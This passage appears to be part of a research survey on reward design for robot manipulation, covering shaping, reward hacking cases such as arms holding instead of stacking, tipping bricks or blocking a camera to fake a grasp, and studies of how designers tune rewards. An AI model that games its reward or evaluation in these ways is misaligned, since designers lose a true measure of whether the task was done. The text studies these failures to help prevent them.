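Distances and completed stages are natural choices for a potential, and Ng and colleagues gave methods for building potentials from both. Manipulation rewards, however, usually return the current value of such a measure at each step rather than its improvement, a distinction drawn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. Most of the terms in ManiSkill's cube reward, the Lift-Cube code and Meta-World's V2 functions reward the arm for its current state.

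Converting added reward terms into potential differences would often remove the objective altogether, because potential-based shaping only preserves the goal set by another reward. Lift-Cube, for example, effectively has no success bonus, so its reaching, lifting and goal terms are the only description of the task that the algorithm receives. If a designer converted these terms, almost every policy would have the same return and the arm would have nothing to learn.

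Designers add other terms to change the best policy. Penalties on torque or jerky commands are meant to make the arm move differently, so a version that left the best policy unchanged would be useless. Latches cause a separate difficulty because they depend on earlier events, whereas the original theorem on potential-based shaping requires a potential that depends only on the current state.

Noise is another reason to reward position instead of progress. If the hand moves 1 centimetre towards the block in one step, that movement is smaller than the average camera error in Luo and colleagues' experiment, so a reward for progress could easily have the wrong sign. A reward for the current distance would also be somewhat wrong, but a hand 5 centimetres away would still usually score better than one 20 centimetres away.

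Some recent rewards come close to the potential form. Pavlichenko and Behnke's change-in-distance reward is a potential difference without the discount factor $\gamma$. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, use a similar difference to train a simulated arm to place one cube on another. Leaving out $\gamma$ is equivalent to adding a small reward of roughly $(1-\gamma)\Phi$ at every step. Their potential is zero or negative and rises towards zero as the cube approaches its target, so the added term is a mild penalty for being far away. The theorem no longer applies, but the penalty is harmless because it favours moving the cube towards its target.

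### How the Lego arm went wrong

Popov and colleagues report three unwanted behaviours that earlier versions of their Lego reward produced, each with a different cause.

In one case, the arm learned a grasp that was useless for stacking. The reach and grasp terms rewarded any hold that met their conditions, including holds that left the brick badly placed for the next stage. The reward lacked a condition that the hold be suitable for stacking.

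In another case, the arm held the brick and did not stack it. The grasp reward stopped before the stacking reward began, so trying to stack meant giving up a steady reward. To illustrate with the levels in the final reward, suppose 100 steps remain and the arm receives 0.5 per step for holding the brick next to its target. If it tries to stack, it receives nothing for 10 steps, then 1 per step for the remaining 90 if it succeeds and nothing if the brick falls. Holding gives a total of 50, while an attempt gives, on average, 90 times its chance of success. Until the arm succeeds in about 56% of its attempts, holding gives more reward. The reward therefore discourages the practice the arm needs to become good at stacking, even though a skilled arm would receive more by stacking.

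In the third behaviour, the arm flipped the brick because the code calculated the grasp reward from the wrong reference point. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes this reward as based on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm can raise by tipping the brick without lifting it. For example, when a brick 6 centimetres long stands on its end, the centre of its former underside is 3 centimetres above the table. Changing the weights would not have helped, because the height of that face did not measure lifting.

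Nouri and colleagues encountered a version of the holding problem when they trained a simulated arm to lift a cube. An earlier reward depended on the cube's absolute height, and the arm hovered at an intermediate height, collecting reward at every step. Their published reward multiplies gains in height by 500 and adds 5 for success. If the earlier version had used the same numbers, holding the cube 5 centimetres up would have earned 25 per step, five times the bonus for success.

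Fairly few cases from manipulation are documented, and researchers seldom publish the reward functions they discarded, so nobody knows how often these faults occur. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning, including one in which a gripper blocked the camera's view so that it appeared to be grasping. They consider shaping rewards particularly vulnerable, because a term meant to encourage exploration or intermediate progress can change which behaviour is optimal.

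### Hackable rewards and more capable learners

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under a reward function $R$. Let $R$ be the proxy used in training and $R^*$ a reward that captures what the designer wants. The pair is *hackable* on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

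$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like an improvement during training but makes the robot worse at its job. The definition doesn't require that training ever makes this switch. Opryshko and colleagues apply the same two inequalities to a single policy update, which does happen during training.

The lifting reward is hackable even when episodes continue after the block is lifted. A policy that lifts the block in 30% of episodes and misses it completely in the rest has an average return over 100 steps of 0.3 × 225, or 67.5. A policy that always grasps the block but never lifts it has a return of 100 and a success rate of zero. The reward therefore ranks the policy that never succeeds above the one that sometimes does, although it ranks a policy that always lifts the block above both.

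Skalse and colleagues showed that hackability is very hard to avoid entirely. If the set of policies includes every stochastic policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping satisfies this condition because it preserves the whole ranking. Almost all other hand-written rewards violate it, including many that train good robots, so the definition is a poor guide to which rewards will cause problems in practice.

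Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained learners on misspecified proxy rewards and varied how capable the learners were, for example by changing the network size, training length, action precision or observation noise. The tasks were controlling traffic, setting restrictions during a simulated epidemic, dosing insulin for simulated patients and playing the Atari game Riverraid. More capable learners often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones.

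In one traffic task, the learner controlled some of the cars on a motorway and its slip road. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the traffic reasonably well. Networks beyond a certain size learned to block the slip road, which kept the motorway moving fast but left the cars behind the blockage stuck. Performance on the designer's goal dropped suddenly as network size increased, so results from the smaller networks gave little warning.

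None of the four tasks involved a robot arm or contact between objects. The closest later evidence comes from Opryshko and colleagues, who planted a loophole in Reacher, a simulated task in which a simple arm moves its tip to a target. The arm received a one-off reward of 50 if it spent 15 consecutive frames in a small region. Random motion was unlikely to earn this reward, but a standard learning algorithm learned to exploit it. This shows that training can find a rare loophole in an arm task, but the loophole was deliberate and the experiment did not compare learners of different strengths.

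Whether a stronger learner makes matters worse with a manipulation reward probably depends on which behavior earns the most reward. When success ends the episode, holding the cube earns more than lifting it promptly, and a better algorithm will more reliably learn to hold it. The arm that failed to stack the brick would have earned more by stacking once it could do so well, so a learner that explored better or picked up the skill faster might have succeeded. The result of Pan and colleagues therefore applies more directly to the cube than to the brick.

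### Repairs within a hand-written reward

If an episode ends at success, the robot can sometimes collect more reward by not finishing, and the obvious fix is a larger success bonus. Gudimella and colleagues set the bonus for each skill above the total reward the arm could still collect by staying in the best unfinished state. In the cube example, a bonus above 100 makes lifting the cube better than never lifting it.

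Without discounting, a bonus for lifting the cube doesn't make lifting now better than lifting later, however large the bonus is. If holding the cube earns 1 per step, an arm that holds it for 99 steps and then lifts collects 99 plus the bonus, while an arm that lifts immediately collects only the bonus. With discounting, one more step of holding still earns 1 but reduces the value of a bonus $b$ to $\gamma b$. Lifting immediately is therefore better when $b(1-\gamma) > 1$, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ means a bonus above 100.

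Gudimella and colleagues also multiplied the rewards by a factor that falls steadily from 1 at the start of the episode to 0 at the time limit. If $n$ steps remain, the best unfinished state earns $w$ per step, and finishing earns a bonus $b$, then finishing now earns more than waiting one step whenever $b > wn$, even without discounting. Their skills had at most 50 steps, so a bonus above $50w$ removes the incentive to wait at any point.

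Nouri and colleagues cured the hovering arm by rewarding only new progress:

$$\Delta(z) = \max(0,\; z - z_{\max})$$

Here $z$ is the cube's height and $z_{\max}$ is the greatest height it has reached so far in the episode. Lifting the cube 10 centimetres earns 50 in total, however long it takes, and hovering earns nothing. With this reward, and with episodes that started from successful grasps, the lifting skill succeeded 98.7% of the time after about 16,000 training steps.

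With this remedy, if the arm lifts the cube 8 centimetres and drops it, the first 8 centimetres of the next attempt earn no reward because they don't exceed the stored maximum. A potential difference would penalise the drop and reward the recovery. The stored maximum also makes the reward non-Markovian, like the latch in Meta-World's first reward set.

A reaching term that keeps rewarding closeness can cause trouble later in the task. An arm that has to put an object down and back away loses reward at every step after letting go. Mosbach and Behnke (2025), in *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning*, avoided this in a reward for picking objects out of clutter. Their reaching term depends on the change in distance between the fingertips and the object, with a weight of 10. A hand that starts 30 centimetres away can gain at most about 3 from it, after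 which the term adds nothing more and the reward for lifting takes over. Backing away by 10 centimetres would bring a single penalty of 1 instead of a loss at every step.

A reward that measures success wrongly needs a better test. In the skill pipeline of Nouri and colleagues, a grasp counts only if both finger pads touch the cube and the cube has risen more than 5 millimetres. The code checks these conditions at least three steps after the fingers close and requires them to hold for two steps in a row. A brick that was tipped rather than lifted would be less likely to pass this test. They also reward the gripper for lining up with the cube's faces before it closes. Later stages need this alignment, so rewarding it discourages unsuitable grasps.

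Penalties for unsafe contact conflict with learning to grasp, because an arm has to touch things to learn. Mosbach and Behnke found that penalising hard contacts significantly hindered exploration. They instead ended the episode when the force on the arm exceeded a limit, with a limit five times as high for the table or bin. A policy then loses more expected reward in a collision as it improves. With 100 steps left, a beginner that expects a reward of 0.1 per step loses 10, while an expert that expects 10 per step loses 1,000. This leaves room for rough contact early in training and gives a skilled policy a strong incentive to avoid it.

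Ending an episode on collision discourages collisions only if the arm would otherwise earn positive rewards. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and the arm is stuck 30 centimetres away with 100 steps left. Continuing would reduce the total reward by 30, while a collision would end the episode with no further penalty, so the rule encourages the arm to crash. Strict limits can also hinder learning. Gudimella and colleagues ended lifting episodes if the object left a narrow cylinder above its starting point, to encourage a straight lift. The rule increased the amount of training needed, and one run failed to find a good policy within 7.5 million steps.

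A designer can also phase out the shaping rewards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which gradually reduces them so that only the original reward remains by the end of training. Luo and colleagues make a similar change in a single step by switching from dense to sparse rewards. In either case, the arm must already succeed sometimes when the shaping ends, or it will have no signal to learn from.

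The most thorough fix is to make the shaping terms unnecessary. Popov and colleagues did this by starting episodes from states along the path of an earlier controller, spread across the whole task. When they had instead started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, the arm still learned nothing from the success-only reward. With the new starting points, some episodes began just before success, where even a clumsy policy could stack the brick by chance. Once the learner could finish from those states, it could learn to finish from slightly earlier ones.

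Learning with a success-only reward from these starting points took 1 million steps, or less than an hour of experience on 16 simulated robots. The full composite reward needed up to 10 million steps when every episode began with both bricks on the table. This comparison leaves out the training of the controller that supplied the starting points, although a human demonstrator could have supplied them instead. The success-only reward gave the arm no grasp reward to protect and no intermediate height to exploit, so the designers only had to get the stacking test right.

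## Tuning a reward by trial and error

Designers rarely get a reward right on the first attempt. They write one, train a policy with it, watch what the robot does, change a weight or a term, and train again. Popov and colleagues repeated this loop several times before their Lego arm stacked bricks, and the developers of Meta-World's V2 rewards went through it for 50 tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which mentions that the loop is jokingly called "graduate student descent", compares versions of it run by language models.

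Trial and error is slow because every change to the reward needs a new training run. Trying every combination of five values for each of the six weights that matter in the Lift-Cube reward would take 15,625 runs. At three hours a run, roughly what Pavlichenko and Behnke needed for their simulated hand, that is more than five years on one GPU. Designers therefore try only a few rewards, chosen by intuition. Two runs with the same reward can also end very differently, so a designer who trains once per reward may mistake a lucky run for a better formula.

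### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto described in 2009 what this search is looking for. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, write the same idea as

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r,D}}\big[M(\tau)\big]$$

Here $M(\tau)$ is the success metric's score for an episode $\tau$, and $\pi_{r,D}$ is the policy that results from training with reward $r$ in the *learning context* $D$, which consists of the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment. The best reward is the one whose trained policy scores highest on the success metric.

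The best reward depends on the training setup as well as the task. If a learner always found the policy with the highest return, no reward would work better than the success metric itself, but real learners run out of time or get stuck. That is why Popov and colleagues got better results on Lego stacking with a composite reward than with a success-only reward, even though stacking was all they wanted. It is also why they no longer needed the composite reward once they changed where episodes began.

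A reward tuned for one learner may be a poor choice for another. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. A reward is overfitted to a learning context if it performs better than some alternative in that context but worse than that alternative across a wider range of contexts.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues studied the problem in Hungry-Thirsty, a task that Singh and colleagues had used. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The success metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

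A reward for this task consists of four numbers:

| State | Success metric | Best reward found by Singh and colleagues | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Singh and colleagues found their reward for a version of the task without a time limit. The reward penalises hunger slightly less when the agent isn't thirsty, which gives the agent a reason to drink before it has ever eaten.

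To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, on 5,196 different rewards, ten times each. They ranked the rewards by the total time the agents stayed fed during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

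Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. One reward kept the agent fed for about 94,000 of a possible 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99. Across four algorithms, with a smaller set of 107 rewards, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Random variation between training runs also lowers these correlations, so the true agreement is probably somewhat higher. For both PPO and A2C, another common algorithm, the best of the 107 rewards was the success metric itself.

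Booth and colleagues then watched 30 reinforcement learning practitioners design rewards. The participants came from four US research universities, and more than half were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could win a $10 bonus if the resulting agent ranked among the ten best. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn from the success metric alone, yet 97% of the participants added shaping.

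Afterwards, the researchers retrained three standard algorithms with every reward each participant had tried. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if one of the same person's discarded rewards clearly beat it with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) submitted an overfitted reward. One of them discarded a reward that kept an agent fed for 138,092 steps during training and submitted one that kept it fed for only 1,031 with the same algorithm. The test does not check whether the submitted reward worked better with the participant's own settings, so some of the 15 may have chosen badly rather than overfitted.

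A more serious problem was that 53% of the participants submitted a reward that misstated the task. Booth and colleagues checked this by computing the best policy for each reward directly, which ruled out a weak learning algorithm as the cause. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

The participant's reward in the table failed in this way, and rough arithmetic shows why. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.5 per step. If the food is three steps away, a typical successful trip takes three steps out, about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and three steps back. The trip earns about 11.4, compared with 8 for staying at the water for the same 16 steps. If the food is nine steps away, a successful trip takes 28 steps and earns about 14, the same as staying. At that distance,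 the agent also becomes thirsty before reaching the food in 61% of attempts, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

Participants thought aloud, and 83% of them chose reward values by judging how good each state was. They gave being hungry but not thirsty a higher value than being hungry and thirsty, often a positive one, because it seemed better. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Overlooking this when designing a reward for a robot arm lets the arm earn more by holding a cube than by lifting it.

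The study covers one small grid task with a known success metric and only four numbers to set. It doesn't measure how often designers of manipulation rewards make these mistakes. Those designers have more numbers to set, and each attempt takes longer.

### What tuning does to comparisons between algorithms

Trial and error is common outside the laboratory study too. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and wrote to some of the researchers. All eight teams that described how they had arrived at their rewards had adjusted weights or terms by hand until the car drove satisfactorily. These papers concern driving, not manipulation, and evidence of the same practice in other fields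 is mostly informal.

Knox and colleagues point out that if a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on the same reward, the comparison is unfair to the rival. They do not object to tuning shaping terms that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, or to correcting the true reward when a robot's behaviour shows that the designer misunderstood the task.

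Tuning also exposes only the faults that appear in the trained robot's behaviour. Knox and colleagues looked for other faults by calculating the return of two imagined trips, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine driving rewards for which they could calculate these returns, seven gave the crash a higher return. A designer may not notice this fault if the trained car rarely crashes.

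In manipulation, a change to Meta-World's rewards distorted published comparisons. At some point the developers replaced the V1 rewards with V2 without documenting the change. Papers from before and after it reported success rates on tasks with the same names, but their robots had learned from different rewards. McLean and colleagues retrained three methods that train one policy on many tasks, using both sets of rewards and ten runs each. The table gives success rates on the ten-task set, in per cent.

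| Method | Published | Retrained with V1 | Retrained with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

The published figures all come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE, which puts MOORE 17 points ahead of Soft Modularization. But the figure for Soft Modularization almost exactly matches the V1 result, while MOORE's comes from V2. When both methods use the same rewards, Soft Modularization leads by 10 points with V1 and by about 2 with V2. MOORE's apparent advantage therefore came largely from the difference in rewards. Some of the gap has another cause, since PaCo and MOORE both scored lower in the V2 reruns than in the published figures.

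The choice of reward also mattered more than the choice of method. Switching from the V1 to the V2 rewards raised PaCo's success rate by 47 points, while the best and worst methods on V2 were only 11 points apart. McLean and colleagues think the V2 rewards helped because they have similar scales across tasks, which makes it easier for one network to estimate returns for all of them. But the effect depends on the algorithm. MAML, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with either set.

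### Treating the written reward as evidence

There is little reason to trust a reward outside the few environments where its designer checked it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Suppose a designer tunes a cube-moving reward on an empty table and includes no penalty for hitting glassware. Adding that penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour during tuning, so the robot can't infer from its absence whether the designer minds broken glass.

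The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $E$ the environment used for testing, and $w$ a guess at the true weights. The probability of writing $\tilde w$ is then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, E) \;\propto\; e^{\beta V_w(\tilde w, E)}$$

where $V_w(\tilde w, E)$ is the expected return, scored with the weights $w$, of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $E$. The constant $\beta$ expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each possible set of true weights. In the glassware example, the data leave the penalty as uncertain as it was before. A robot that plans cautiously will then keep away from the glass.

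Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world where the designer had planned for grass and dirt but not for lava. The robot drove through the lava when it followed the written reward literally, but went around it when it combined inverse reward design with cautious planning. The same caution could make a robot avoid harmless new objects. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out how a robot would behave under many alternative rewards. That is quick in a small grid, but for a robot arm each alternative could require its own training run.

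Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same reasoning to make the designer's job easier. Designers usually look for one reward that works in every test environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combine them:

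$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, E_i)$$

A set of weights is likely to be the true one if it explains why each written reward worked in the environment it was written for. The robot then plans with the average of the likely sets of weights.

In one study, 60 people recruited online set four weights for a simulated seven-jointed arm, one each for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Participants saw the path the arm should take and adjusted sliders until the arm followed it. Across this study and a grid-world study with 30 people, designing rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average. It also reduced *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible true reward, by 69.8% in new environments.

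In further grid-world tests, the method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two, the trade-offs were simple under either method, and with all five, each environment was as complicated as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

Unlike most designers, participants in these studies could see the behaviour they were aiming for and could use a planner to see the effect of new weights without a long training run. Designers also have to decide which environments to use. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that searches for environments where the current reward leads to the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. Fourteen robotics experts tried the method, revising driving rewards over four rounds.

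### Checking a reward against a ranking

A designer can check a reward without training anything by comparing it with a person's ranking of recorded episodes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which applies Kendall's tau to pairs of episodes:

$$\sigma = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{\sqrt{(n_+ + n_- + n_r)(n_+ + n_- + n_h)}}$$

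Here $n_+$ is the number of pairs whose returns are in the same order as the person's ranking, and $n_-$ is the number whose returns are in the opposite order. For ties, $n_r$ is the number of pairs with equal returns that the person did not rank equally, and $n_h$ is the number with different returns that the person ranked equally. The score runs from −1 to 1.

The lifting reward of Luo and colleagues can be scored on three example episodes. In the first, the arm lifts the block promptly. In the second, it grasps the block and holds it on the table until time runs out. In the third, it never moves. A person would rank them in that order. If episodes end at success, holding earns the highest return, so the returns rank two of the three pairs as the person would and reverse the other, for a score of $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. If episodes continue after success, lifting earns the highest return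 and the score is 1. The designer could find the holding problem this way before training any policy.

In tasks that never end, adding potential-based shaping does not change the score, provided the compared episodes start from the same distribution of states. The score reflects only the behaviour in the recorded episodes. If none of them showed a tipped brick, a reward that favours tipping could still score 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied episodes. In Hungry-Thirsty, they found that scores from 12 episodes closely tracked those from 1,200.

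The researchers tested the score with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two Hungry-Thirsty rewards. Without the score, participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the score, they picked it 93% of the time, and with the score and a chart of the rankings, they picked it 95% of the time. They also reported a lower mental workload. The researchers generated the expert's ranking from the success metric itself, so the study doesn't account for the work of ranking episodes or the errors people make in ranking them.

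Writing a reward is harder than choosing between two finished ones, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a craft has to land on a pad between two flags. Everyone saw the returns for pairs of episodes that an expert had compared, and six people also saw the alignment score. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The average and standard error for the group without the score imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did.

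The score did not make tuning quick. Participants who had it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a computer choose the weights instead, by maximising a smooth version of the score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big]$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two episodes in a pair, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred episode 1 and −1 otherwise. As the constant $\alpha$ grows, the formula approaches the original score. Because tanh levels off, a pair that the reward ranks badly wrong has almost no influence on the weights. This limits the harm from mislabelled pairs, but it can also cause the method to ignore a correct label.

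With 148 comparisons from one person, the learned Lunar Lander rewards led to a 70% success rate, about the same as the rewards people had tuned using the score. The standard method of learning from comparisons reached 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. The task's own hand-written reward reached 100%.

Muslimani and colleagues also tried the method on Reacher, the simulated arm task in which Opryshko and colleagues had planted a loophole. They judged the trained arms by their return under Reacher's own reward, where values closer to zero are better. The new method averaged −23.3 and the standard one −30.6, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Arms trained directly on Reacher's own reward averaged −3.5. Those arms had the advantage of being trained on the measure used to judge them, but the gap is still large for such a simple task, given that each learned reward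 used nearly 10,000 comparisons.

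## Rewards that read the simulator's hidden state

Tuning a reward changes its weights but not the measurements it uses. A program can read all of these measurements from a simulator's memory, but a real arm's sensors can provide only some of them.

| Measurement | Source on a real arm |
|---|---|
| Position of the hand | Calculated from the joint angles |
| Opening of the fingers | A position sensor in the gripper |
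| Contact with the object | Touch sensors, or a guess from how far the fingers have closed |
| Position and height of the object | No direct measurement |
| Distance from hand to object | Requires the object's position |
| Distance from object to goal | Requires the object's position |

Every term in the Lift-Cube reward, even the one for closing the fingers, uses the cube's position, so no part of the reward can be computed without locating the cube.

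Popov and colleagues expected to need extra instrumentation on a real table. They would have needed it even without the shaping terms, because a program still has to know where the Lego bricks are to tell whether one is stacked on the other. Their early work on policies that learn from camera images reached about 80% success at grasping, but training such a policy still requires a reward.

### How laboratories measured the reward

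*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways laboratories had obtained rewards on real robots: computer vision systems that located the objects, task-specific rules that computed a reward from camera pixels, and sensors installed in the workspace.

A door is a fairly easy object to fit with a sensor, because a single angle describes how far it has opened. Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, attached an orientation sensor to the back of a door and trained two seven-jointed arms to pull doors open. The reward was

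$$r = -c_1\, d(h, e) + c_2\,\big[d_i - d(q_o, q)\big] - c_3 \lVert u \rVert^2$$

Here $d$ measures distance, $h$ is the position of the handle when the door is closed, $e$ is the position of the end of the arm, and $u$ is the action. The sensor supplied $q$, the door's current orientation. $d_i$ is the distance from the closed door's orientation to the target orientation $q_o$, so the middle term starts at zero and grows as the door opens.

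Only $q$ needed a new sensor. The joint angles gave $e$, and $h$ was a constant because the door stood in the same place in every episode. In simulation, the door's position varied within a 20 by 10 centimetre rectangle, but the laboratory had no automatic way to move a real door between episodes. The two arms learned the task in about 2.5 hours and then opened the door in all 20 trials.

Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built servo motors into a valve, a box and a door. Each motor measured the object's position and also returned the object to its starting position for the next attempt. For the valve, which a robot hand had to turn by 180 degrees, the reward was

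$$r = -|\Delta\theta| + 10\cdot\mathbb{1}[\,|\Delta\theta| < 0.1\,] + 50\cdot\mathbb{1}[\,|\Delta\theta| < 0.05\,]$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the remaining angle and each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the angles are in radians, the bonuses begin about 6 and 3 degrees from the target. A sensor that was wrong by 3 degrees could therefore cost the hand 50 points at a step when the valve was exactly on target. With the motors' readings, the hand learned to turn the valve in 7.4 hours and to flip the box in 4.1. Opening the door, which also required an arm, took 15.6 hours.

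Loose objects are harder to measure because they can move in any direction. Gupta, Eppner and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation for a Soft Robotic Hand from Human Demonstration*, put light-emitting markers on a valve lever, the beads of an abacus and a bottle, and tracked them with a motion-capture system. A person first did each task by hand while the system recorded the markers. The robot's reward fell as the squared distance between the markers' current path and the recorded one grew. The policy also took the markers' positions as input, so it still needed the tracking system after training.

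Liquids can't carry markers, so for *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids* (2016), Schenck and Fox heated the water to about 93°C and filmed it with a thermal camera. A temperature threshold then separated the liquid from the rest of the image. They used the resulting labels to train networks that recognise liquid and to estimate how much had reached the container.

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) uses the simplest measurement in this group to train seven arms to pick objects out of bins. After each attempt, the arm dropped whatever it was holding, and a program compared camera images to check for an object, a method called background subtraction. A successful grasp earned a reward of 1, and each earlier step received a penalty of 0.05. The test didn't require knowing what the object was or where it had been, so the robots could practise unattended at night and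 at weekends. They made 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot-hours. The reward gave no credit for getting close, but a rough scripted policy supplied early attempts, 15–30% of which succeeded.

These methods worked because the engineers designed each measurement for one task. A hinge sensor is no use for scoring a Lego tower, and a test for a dropped object doesn't detect whether a cup is upright. Markers are still in use, though sometimes only for recording demonstrations. For *DexCanvas* (2025), a dataset of human hand movements, the developers 3D-printed every object with mounts for four markers and tracked the markers 120 times a second. They then trained a policy in simulation, with a reward for moving the virtual object along the recorded path.

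### Learning after the robot leaves the laboratory

The objection that simulator-based rewards are unrealistic can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that a robot can't keep learning where it can't compute its reward. The second is that algorithms look better with a perfect reward than they would in a real workspace. The third is that when a program has to estimate the state, a learner can exploit the program's errors.

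*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) argues that a robot whose reward depends on added sensors can't keep learning in places without them. If the reward depends on a separate vision system, learning is limited by the quality of that system, which doesn't improve as the robot practises.

In grasping experiments by Kalashnikov and colleagues, a policy trained only on the stored attempts picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. After about 28,000 more attempts, made while the policy was being updated, it succeeded 96% of the time, and its failure rate fell by more than two thirds. A robot that could not score its new attempts would have missed this improvement.

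The claim is true of any particular hand-written reward, but a robot can sometimes learn from a different reward. Zhu, Yu and colleagues trained a three-fingered hand whose only sensor was a camera, using a reward learned from example images of success. The hand learned to move beads on an abacus in 5 hours and to turn a valve in 17. Learning to turn the valve took only 7.4 hours in the earlier experiment with servo motors, but the two experiments used different success tests, and the later one also removed the motors that reset the valve.

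Resets are a separate obstacle to learning on site. In a simulated version of the experiment, the hand had to move a loose object to a target position. Without resets, it learned to keep the object near the target during training but performed poorly when the object started elsewhere, because it had had little practice moving the object there. A laboratory can add equipment for resets as well. Zhu, Yu and colleagues mention one that used a second robot to pick up the balls its robot hand had dropped. A home or warehouse robot would need both a reward and some way to get varied practice.

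### Comparing algorithms under a perfect reward

The same simulated task shows how much better a perfect reward can make an algorithm look. Zhu, Yu and colleagues trained one standard algorithm with each of two rewards, one computed from the object's exact position and one learned from examples of success. The table gives the approximate number of training samples the algorithm needed with each reward to bring the object close to its target on average, over three runs.

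| Policy's input | Reward | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | Exact | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Exact state | Learned | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Camera images | Exact | 800,000 | Never reached |
| Camera images | Learned | Never reached | Never reached |

With resets and exact state, training took 3.5 times as long with the learned reward as with the exact one. When images replaced the exact state, the algorithm learned only with the exact reward. The top-left result alone is therefore a poor predictor of how the algorithm would perform in a real workspace.

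If two algorithms receive the same perfect reward in simulation, both have the same advantage, so the better one may still be better on a real robot. The ranking becomes unreliable when one algorithm tolerates errors in the reward better than the other. The experiment in the table used a single algorithm, so it shows that performance was inflated but not that a ranking would change.

### When a measurement error earns a reward

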